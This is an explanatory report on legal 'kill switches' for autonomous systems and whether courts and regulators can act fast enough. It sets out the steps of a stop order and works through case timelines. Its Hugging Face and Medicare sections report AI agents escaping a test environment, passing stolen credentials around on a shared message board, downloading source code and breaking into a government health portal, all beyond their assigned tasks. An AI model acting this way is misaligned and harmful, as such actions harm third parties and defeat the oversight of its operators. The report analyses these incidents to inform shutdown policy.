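# Legal power to shut down autonomous systems, and whether courts and human reviewers can act fast enough

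## What a legal off switch is and what it has to do

A legal off switch is a power in law to order someone to slow, restrict or stop an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, trading programs and AI agents (language models that run code, send messages or spend money through other software). A stop order is the binding instruction that an official or judge issues under this power. Legislators and newspapers usually call the off switch a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies that term to anything that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to a harmful event, and cites refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt production when conditions become hazardous.

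Operators in a refinery's control room have both the controls to close a valve and the authority to use them, so they don't need a judge's permission. When one firm builds an AI system, a second rents it and a third hosts it, the ability to shut it down and the authority to do so are held by different parties.

### The power and the means

A shutdown capability is the technical means by which an operator can slow, restrict or stop its system. It can exist without a legal off switch. COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending, influenced bail and sentencing decisions in American courts for years, while journalists and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Stopping its use would have been technically easy, but according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), neither the courts that heard the challenges nor any other institution did so.

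A report that California published in November 2026 proposes letting officials order an immediate halt to a dangerous AI model. The state does not have that power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A developer could therefore obey an order in full while copies of its model kept running elsewhere.

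Some drafters now treat the legal power to shut a system down separately from the means of doing so. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists Californian recommendations that include the shutdown power and, as a separate item, a duty on large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The AI Kill Switch Act also includes both, though the bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure but does not empower any public authority to use it.

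Perez found that legal or institutional authority to stop an AI system was missing more often than the technology to do so. The study had two language models from rival companies classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but absent, with authority missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. That ratio depends a good deal on a coding rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Among systems that act on their own over many steps, technology was missing more often, in 30 of 35 cases. That sample is small, only six of the 30 were software agents, and the labels for autonomy were among the less reliable ones. Still, if a legislature created only a power to order a stop, without a duty to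 maintain the means of stopping, agent operators might be unable to obey the orders.

### Why even a red button needs rules

The red stop button beside an escalator is about the simplest shutdown capability there is. The danger is visible, and anyone may press the button, usually safely. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

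People can also press the button needlessly, and the abrupt stop may throw riders off their feet. London's railway byelaws therefore punish needless use with a fine. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority launched a publicity campaign after the Davis death. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes, but one rescue cannot show that the campaign was the reason.

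From cases like these Perez draws four questions that any arrangement for stopping a machine has to answer:

- What can be stopped? He calls this "technical affordances", and it includes where an operator can intervene, how quickly, and what damage the halt itself may do.
- Who may stop it? This is "interruption authority": who holds the power, under which conditions, and over whose objection.
- On what evidence? He speaks of "epistemic triggers". A trigger, in plainer terms, is the event or level of evidence that permits or requires a stop order.
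- Whose knowledge counts? Under "epistemic standing" he asks whether a bystander's word is enough or whether only an expert's will do.

His answers change a great deal from one technology to the next.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped | The whole machine, at once | The process, in stages; an abrupt halt can itself cause a release | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Parts of the system, while other parts may keep running |
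| Who may stop it | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure firm, each for its own part |
| On what evidence | A visible accident | Thresholds that technical standards and licences fix in advance | Rulebook signals for each role | Largely the firm's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts | Anybody's | Certified experts and officials | Passengers and staff | Split among developer, deployer and user |

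The second and fourth questions are easy to confuse. A refinery worker may be the first to smell a leak but have no right to shut the unit down. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California dealt with this by requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

For AI, most of these questions are still open. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the legal commentator Kevin Frazier (2026) finds current bills unclear about who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

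### Courts, public authorities and review panels

Three kinds of body might hold the power. The first is a court, which acts when somebody asks it to. American workplace-safety inspectors, for instance, cannot shut a factory themselves, even when workers' lives are at immediate risk. The Secretary of Labor, who heads their department, has to ask a federal judge to order it. The second is a public authority with its own stop power, which can act without first going to a judge. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own emergency order, within days of the second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause.

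A review panel is a group of experts or trained reviewers who examine a system or its outputs. A statute could give a panel binding power to stop a system, but panels often only advise. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can issue an alert about a general-purpose AI model, which may lead officials to investigate. The panel cannot compel access to the model on its own or require anyone to act on its findings.

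These bodies can supervise a system by stopping it entirely or by checking its decisions one at a time. Stopping it makes sense when it errs systematically. Perez observes that someone refused a loan by a bank's software wants that decision reviewed and has little interest in shutting down the model. From January 2027, Colorado will give consumers a right to request human review of an adverse decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

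Stopping a system takes one decision, though that decision may do serious harm because it also ends everything the system was doing well. Checking a system's decisions requires reviewers in proportion to its output. It therefore depends on review capacity, the number of decisions reviewers can examine properly in a given time. It is also prone to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong.

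### Permission first, or examination afterwards

Lawsuits often last years, so courts can issue interim orders, which temporarily bind the parties before the judge has decided the case. The two main forms in American courts are the temporary restraining order, which is short and urgent, and the preliminary injunction, which can last until judgment. The judge works from incomplete evidence and may rule for the side that eventually loses. When LinkedIn blocked the data company hiQ from copying information off its site, hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court upheld the injunction twice. More than five years after the dispute began, the trial court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on such copying, and hiQ agreed to a permanent injunction against itself.

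In judicial review, a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully, that is, whether it had the power it used, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. The judge does not normally reassess how dangerous the activity was. When the US government suspended deepwater drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, a district court blocked the suspension because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

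Whether a regulator needs permission before it acts or faces review afterwards determines who is harmed by delay. The workplace inspector needs permission first, so the danger may continue while the government asks for it. The FAA could act at once and answer to a court later, which protects passengers sooner but leaves an airline with the losses if the grounding was a mistake. Some statutes combine the two approaches. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, for up to sixty days, where going to court first is impracticable. California's proposal leans towards acting first. According to UA.News, an order would bind immediately, and the developer could then challenge it and seek a temporary injunction.

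People can also review the machine's own acts either before or after they happen. A bank can require an employee to approve each payment before it goes out, or let the payments go out and audit them at the end of the month.

### What "machine speed" means

A system works at machine speed when it completes its next act before a person could properly consider the last one. How much trouble this speed causes for the law depends on what the system does.

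The fastest trading programs send and cancel orders in well under a thousandth of a second. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Halting the agent does not undo the trades it has already made, and reversing them is slow and expensive, if it is possible at all.

A driverless car adjusts its steering and brakes many times a second, and at 50 kilometres an hour it travels almost 14 metres a second. No court or regulator can intervene in a collision while it is happening. A legal stop can only protect people from later harm, as when California suspended the driverless permits of the taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

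Software agents act more slowly, often taking seconds per action, but many can run at once. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026), arguing for the AI Kill Switch Act, which he sponsors, attributed "tens of thousands of actions" to a single model. Investigators later found about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face's own security measures ended the intrusion before anyone there knew its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

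Even inside a company, people need time to decide whether an alarm is real. OpenAI told members of Congress that its staff have 30 minutes to verify one, according to the blog post *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). This check does not involve a judge, regulator or any other outside party.

### The steps of a legal stop

When the state does the stopping, the work runs roughly in this order:

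1. **Detect.** Someone notices the harm or a sign of it. Alarms alone do not guarantee this: at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff misread the alarms from a gas release that killed four workers.
2. **Attribute.** Someone works out which system is responsible and who controls it.
3. **Notify.** The information reaches a body that has power to act.
4. **Prove.** Officials or claimants assemble enough evidence to meet the trigger.
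5. **Decide.** The court or authority grants or refuses the order and settles how far it extends.
6. **Serve.** The order formally reaches the party that must obey it.
7. **Carry out.** That party uses its shutdown capability to bring the system to a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and the halt itself causes none. The order may demand a finer cut than the technology allows: in June 2026 Anthropic, told to bar foreign nationals from two models, could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both from everyone.
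8. **Review.** A court or a higher official examines whether the order was lawful and whether it should continue.
9. **Restart.** Someone with authority to do so decides that the system may run again, and on what conditions.

The order can vary. The FAA decided to ground the aircraft before it could prove a cause. Restarting flights took far longer than stopping them. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, about twenty months later, on condition that each aircraft first received specified corrections. Hugging Face skipped attribution because it could act on its own machines. An English court has issued an injunction against unidentified people to stop them from spreading a woman's stolen photographs, but such an injunction still requires someone within the court's reach to comply with it.

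The first seven steps make up the legal delay, the time from the start of harmful conduct until a stop order takes effect. The order comes in time only if this delay is shorter than the time to irreversible harm, which is counted from the same moment until damage occurs that nobody can undo. A regulator may have months to stop a biased scoring program, although each person the program wrongly keeps in jail loses days that no later order can restore. A trading program may do irreversible harm before anyone makes the first telephone call. For which systems and harms can people complete the seven steps in time?

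## Working out how much time there is

Anyone who designs or uses a legal off switch can estimate how long each of the seven steps would take, add up the estimates and compare the total with the time to irreversible harm:

> legal delay = detection + attribution + notice + proof + decision + service + execution
>
> The order comes in time only if: legal delay < time to irreversible harm

"Execution" here means carrying out the order. Both clocks run even while the harm goes unnoticed. The sum assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If officials collect proof while engineers are still tracing the source, only the longer of those two steps counts.

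None of the three incidents below ended with a stop order, so they don't show how long a judge or regulator would have taken to issue one. We do have dates for most of the other steps.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One morning, its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, began making trades that no customer wanted. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software onto one of the router's eight servers. An obsolete function on that server kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' own orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4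 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only an average, because Knight took the loss on the shares it was left holding, not at a steady rate while the router ran.

Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as the market opened at 9:30. The cause was harder to find because the account that received the trades also held positions from other sources. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too.

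Knight could legally disconnect its own router without anyone's permission, but the SEC found that the firm's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. Even if a regulator had understood the whole problem at 9:30 and a judge had signed an order at 9:40, Knight would already have lost about $100 million at the average rate, and someone at the firm would still have had to find the right thing to switch off.

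The SEC issued its order on 16 October 2013, 441 days after the trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the exchanges. The SEC was punishing a past failure and had no reason to hurry, so the 441 days are a poor guide to how fast it could act in an emergency.

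### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

The harm at Hugging Face built up over days. In its technical report, OpenAI dates its agents' compromise of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve customers, to 11–13 July. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential settings to an agent. Twenty-six minutes later, credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the agents' shared message board. By 00:50 on 13 July, some 44 hours after the first leak, agents had downloaded Hugging Face's source code. The company could replace stolen credentials, but an order issued after the download could not make the code secret again.

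Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) summarises the company's own reconstruction, in which the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The reconstruction begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' escape and preparations, and it covers roughly 17,600 actions, 44 per cent of them on Saturday 11 July. Several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody gave them enough weight or put them together in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

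A regulator following events from outside could have learned very little before the attack was over:

- 11–13 July: Neither company had announced anything. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by autonomous agents and said that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. A regulator now knew about the attack but had nobody to whom it could address an order.
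- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about activity on the company's own systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, still unaware of any connection with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. As Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts, Hugging Face had already done so after the break-in, and that was how OpenAI realised it was the source. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still reporting that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack.
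- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role. Only now could a regulator without inside information have put a name on a stop order.

Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the production compromise and seven from its end. OpenAI is the main source for the later dates. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. But Hugging Face's disclosure independently confirms that the company could not name the source on 16 July.

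An order on 21 July would have come too late for Hugging Face, but it might have protected someone else, because OpenAI was still shutting down the family of research models that had driven the attack. OpenAI reported that all their workloads had stopped by 23 July. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was willing to act and had full control of its own machines, yet it took ten days to get from the first halted test run to the last shutdown.

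### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament, puts the break-in at around four to five in the morning, Canberra time. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and retrieved data that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

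The Australian government's own systems had not caught the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took 55 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, 84 in all. The company said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

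More time passed on the Australian side. The email arrived at 2:42 am in a public tips inbox that staff checked once a day. They opened it about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began testing the claim on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

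### Where the time went

Each table entry gives the time from the start of the harm to the end of the step. For Hugging Face, the start is the first leak from its production systems on 11 July.

| | Detect | Attribute | Notify | Prove | Decide | Serve | Carry out | First irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Minutes | Unknown | Unknown | 441 days, for a penalty | No stop order | No stop order | About 45 minutes, by Knight | Seconds |
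| Hugging Face | Under 3 days; exact time unknown | 9 days | 5 days at most, with no culprit named | Unknown | No stop order | No stop order | 2 days 10 hours, by Hugging Face | Under 2 days |
| Medicare portal | 55 days at most | 55 days at most | 84 days | 89 days, to confirm the flaw | No stop order | No stop order | Unknown | About an hour |

In the Medicare case, detection and attribution ended at the same time because OpenAI found the break-in in its own records and so knew whose agent was responsible.

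If Australia had sought a stop order on 15 September, the judge had taken two days, and service and execution had taken one more, the legal delay would have been 89 + 2 + 1 = 92 days. An instant ruling would have cut this to 90 days, or by about 2 per cent. If OpenAI had sent its email one day after documenting the incident, the 92-day delay would have fallen by 28 days, to 64. In the Hugging Face case, there would have been no defendant even if a judge had sat throughout the weekend of the attack.

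### Which steps matter at which speed

When irreversible harm takes seconds to minutes, as with bad trades, car collisions or files copied from a poorly protected server, detecting the problem and carrying out the shutdown take all the available time. People have to decide beforehand what proof is enough and what action will follow, as stock exchanges do with automatic market-wide halts. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its router left the firm with about $6.65 billion in positions after 45 minutes. At that average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

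When harm unfolds over hours to days, there is some time for outside intervention, but detection and attribution take up most of it. Computer intrusions often unfold at this speed, although Security Magazine has reported an AI-driven intrusion that took less than an hour from start to finish, according to a security vendor. Investigators can use AI to work faster. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the safety filters on commercial models blocked requests containing attack code, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines.

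If investigators could name the operator within an hour, a judge who took a day would cause most of the delay, and an emergency hearing would be worthwhile. Serving the order could also become the obstacle. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had belonged to a Chinese company. An American judge could then have had the operator's name, the evidence and a signed order, but little means of making the company obey.

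When harm develops over weeks to years, proving the case and reaching a decision usually take longest. Officials tend to know which system is involved and who runs it, and the dispute is over whether the system causes the harm and whether that harm justifies a shutdown. Examples include biased scoring programs and risks that recur across a fleet, such as those behind the Cruise suspension and the 737 MAX grounding. A faster court or a lower standard of proof can save months in these cases.

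One system can do harm at several speeds, so the time available has to be worked out separately for each harm. The Medicare agent copied data in about an hour, and nobody could undo that afterward. If it had left a way into the server, the danger could have lasted all summer, and an order in August would still have been useful.

### Fast actions and slow harm

A program can act in milliseconds but do its damage over years, so courts may still have time to limit the harm. COMPAS could score a defendant almost at once, but the detention that followed might last for weeks, and the program itself stayed in use for years.

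The test at the start of the section is too strict for harm of this sort, because it treats irreversible harm as a single moment. For example, a scoring program that wrongly keeps three people a week in jail would harm 312 people if left running for two years. An order that takes effect after six months would come too late for 78 of them but spare the other 234. A late order is therefore far better than none, although each further week of legal argument means three more people are wrongly kept in jail.

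Perez's incident data offer some indirect support for this view. Legal or institutional authority was mostly what was missing in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, but not physical harm. Many of these non-physical harms build up gradually, and new legal powers might reach them. But Perez sorted incidents by type of harm, not by speed, so his figures don't show how many were slow enough for a court to act.

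Harm that builds slowly can also take a long time to detect. A single wrong score looks much like a correct one, and a pattern of errors may appear only after someone has compared thousands of scores.

Fast harm may still follow a long period of warning. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the faulty router, starting at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened. The bad trading lasted about half that long. At OpenAI, a security alert on 27 June led responders to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, the company took the store offline, rebuilt it, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store had come online.

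Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Knight's emails contained the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the obsolete function but gave little indication of a $460 million loss, and staff did not generally read messages of that type. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which left enough time for an emergency hearing. But the alert went to OpenAI's own staff, so a regulator with full power to order a stop would have had no reason to use that power.

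## Choosing who may order a stop

Under American safety law, who has the power to stop dangerous work depends on the industry. A factory inspector has to ask for a court order, while a mine inspector can order everyone out on the spot. The four statutes below show how much delay a legislature adds when it decides who must agree to a stop, though Congress did not write them with AI agents in mind.

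### Four designs from safety law

In an ordinary workplace, the inspector, the Secretary of Labor and a judge must agree in turn before a stop is ordered. *Injunction proceedings*, a section of the U.S. Code, covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure someone before normal enforcement removes them. An inspector who finds such a danger must warn the workers and the employer and recommend court action to the Secretary, who has no statutory deadline to act. In an emergency, the judge can issue an order without notifying the employer, but it lasts five days at most.

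If the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to act, workers can ask a court to make the Secretary file a petition. Workers at a plant owned by the food company Maid-Rite tried this in July 2020 because they thought the firm was doing too little to protect them from COVID-19. They had already complained without success to the inspectors' agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and the court dismissed their suit too, according to Fisher Phillips' *Workers Aim to Outmaneuver OSHA and Seek Court Relief*. Eighteen months later, their lawyers were still arguing on appeal, in FarmSTAND's *Opening Brief* (2022), that OSHA's arbitrary inaction was enough to let them sue under the statute. Lewis Brisbois' *Third Circuit*, a law firm's account of the case, describes this kind of suit as a remedy for cases where an inspector has already found an imminent danger.

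Workers can refuse a task that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. Refusing gets the worker out of danger but doesn't stop the machine, so it would do little to protect pedestrians near a faulty driverless car.

Under the U.S. Code, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to withdraw people from that area, without needing anyone else's agreement. The order must be written and signed, and must describe the danger in detail. The operator has 30 days to challenge it before a review commission, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend it in the meantime. A mistaken order can therefore keep part of a mine closed until the commission has held a hearing, unless the inspector's own agency lifts it first.

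Congress reserved this power for imminent danger. Where a hazard is still developing and existing technology cannot remove it, the inspector can only issue a notice. The Secretary must then investigate and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue its own 60-day order against air pollution when a lawsuit would be too slow. Under the U.S. Code, it must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. If it sues within the 60 days, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees. Until 1990 the limit was 24 hours, so officials had to start preparing a lawsuit almost as soon as they signed the order. The longer limit gives them time to collect evidence, but a polluter may wait two months before the EPA has to justify the order to a judge.

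EPA's *Guidance on Section 303 of the Clean Air Act* (1999) describes the section as a "gap-filling" emergency power that covers a wide range of dangers. A power of that kind would suit AI, where harm may come from something that no specific rule anticipates. But broad wording can also leave officials unsure of what they may do. EPA has a similar emergency power over drinking water. Its inspector general found that the agency's regional office had enough information to issue an emergency order in June 2015, during the contamination crisis in Flint, Michigan. The office did not do so, partly because EPA wrongly concluded that it lacked the authority.

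The FAA has the most discretion. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, its head can issue an order immediately, with or without notice, if he or she believes an aviation safety emergency requires it. The agency must then begin a proceeding at once, but the statute sets no expiry date for the order.

| | Workplace | Mine | Air pollution | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Inspector, Secretary and judge | Inspector | Judge, or EPA alone if a lawsuit would be too slow | Head of the FAA |
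| How long the order lasts | Five days if the employer had no notice; otherwise as the court decides | Until someone changes or cancels it | 60 days, plus 14 or more if EPA sues | No fixed limit |
| Main protection against a mistake | A judge decides first | Written reasons, and a hearing afterwards | Checks beforehand, and a court after 60 days | A proceeding that begins at once |

### Judge or regulator

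Judges are more independent than regulators. A regulator that approved a system may be reluctant to admit that it is dangerous, and one that answers to a minister may come under political pressure. A judge usually has neither problem, but knows less about the technology and can act only when someone brings a case. Perez adds that an agency can keep supervising a company after an order, whereas a judge who orders a company to delete a model may be unable to check that it did.

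The strongest argument against letting officials act alone is the risk of abuse. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led the company to withdraw two models from all users. Perez recounts that the department pointed to a known way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had comparable abilities. Full access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Without published reasons, outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order. Even a mine inspector has to write down what the danger is, which takes very little time.

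Officials can also be too slow to use a power they have. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX without asking a judge, but it did so two days after China. European law leaves officials less choice in some cases. The Seveso Directive, which covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals, requires governments to prohibit a site's operation if its safety measures are seriously deficient. Officials still have to judge whether the deficiencies are serious, but if they decide they are, they must order the stop.

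Of the four designs, only those for mines and aviation are reliably fast enough for a system that can do irreversible harm within hours. Their main weakness is that a wrongful order can last too long. A legislature could reduce that risk without delaying the order by requiring written reasons, as in mining, and an expiry date, as in air pollution. Where harm builds up over months, as with a biased scoring program, there is usually time to go to a judge first.

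### Auditors, board committees and embedded evaluators

Mine inspectors can act quickly partly because they are at the mine and can see the danger. AI regulators have mostly had to wait for companies to tell them what went wrong, as Australia did after the Medicare break-in. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could learn of a problem much sooner.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed such "embedded evaluators" in September 2026, together with coordinated checkpoints as AI systems become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement. According to Perez, however, these plans address the pace of development but not how anyone would stop a system that is already running. It is therefore unclear whether an evaluator who found a dangerous fault could do more than report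 it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, also relies on outside scrutiny. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control:

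- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes a separate assessment;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is a power to inspect and report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing. Two companies could therefore have very different audits. The document fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility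 Accord* (2026), and Perez found no stop provision in it.

The board committee comes closest to having the power to order a stop. Fixing a problem could mean shutting down a model, and a board can authorise its committee to order that. But the accord does not require the board to give the committee this authority, and it sets no deadline for the committee. The directors may be independent of the company's managers, but they must still look after the company's interests, which may conflict with those of the people its model endangers.

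None of these arrangements clearly gives an outside panel the power to order a halt, and the EU's scientific panel can only alert officials. A legislature could create such a power. Under the U.S. Code, if a mine inspector lifts a withdrawal order too early, the miners' representative can ask a review commission to reinstate it. The commission is independent of the inspector's department, and its decision is binding. But reviewing an order after a hearing is slower than issuing one in an emergency. A panel meant for emergencies would probably need one member on duty who could order a short halt until the others met.

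### Companies as their own regulators

The company that runs a system usually has the best evidence and can stop it fastest. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down the research models behind the Hugging Face attack without an order from anyone. But it had let its cyber test continue after the alert of 27 June, and nobody outside the company could overrule that decision. Stopping a system delays a company's work and costs it money, so the company has a reason to treat a doubtful warning as a false alarm.

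Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework that commits it to delay or withhold a model in certain circumstances. Perez classes all three as having no legal force, and each company can rewrite its own framework. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its rivals. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies publicly called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development.

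A voluntary pause can still involve government pressure. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest, at the government's request. According to Perez, the government was relying on voluntary agreements with AI companies. Such a request can work faster than a court order, but it gives the company no formal decision to challenge and the public no findings to examine.

A cloud provider or platform can also cut off somebody else's system, but its legal right to do so is less certain. In 2000 a federal court granted eBay a preliminary injunction against Bidder's Edge, whose program kept collecting data from eBay's site despite attempts to block it. In 2003 California's highest court refused to apply the same legal theory to emails Intel wanted to stop, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation. Perez expects disputes over blocking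 AI agents to start from cases like these.

### Who has actually stopped AI systems

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database also shows how often each of these parties has intervened. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents without seeing each other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed in advance and decided the hard cases himself. The table covers the 1,213 incidents he kept, which date from 2003 to 2026.

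| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by an infrastructure provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A built-in technical cut-off | 32 | 2.6% |
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |

Companies made the most stops. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. But companies run the systems, so they can act in almost every incident, whereas a judge has to wait for a lawsuit. The counts therefore don't show that companies are the best choice to hold the power to order a stop, and they also don't measure how quickly each stop came.

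Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, which governs what the state may do and includes constitutional and human-rights law. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. The other 13 came from private claims such as breach of contract.

The figure of 972 includes some cases in which people responded. A stop had to interrupt the system's use, so withdrawing the system after the harm was complete did not count. When a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop. He did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, though the difference between the two cases is not obvious.

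### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and did not. The coding found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. Perez broke down the other 632, where either authority or technology was missing, by type of harm and, separately, by how independently the system acted:

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
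|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Type of system** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
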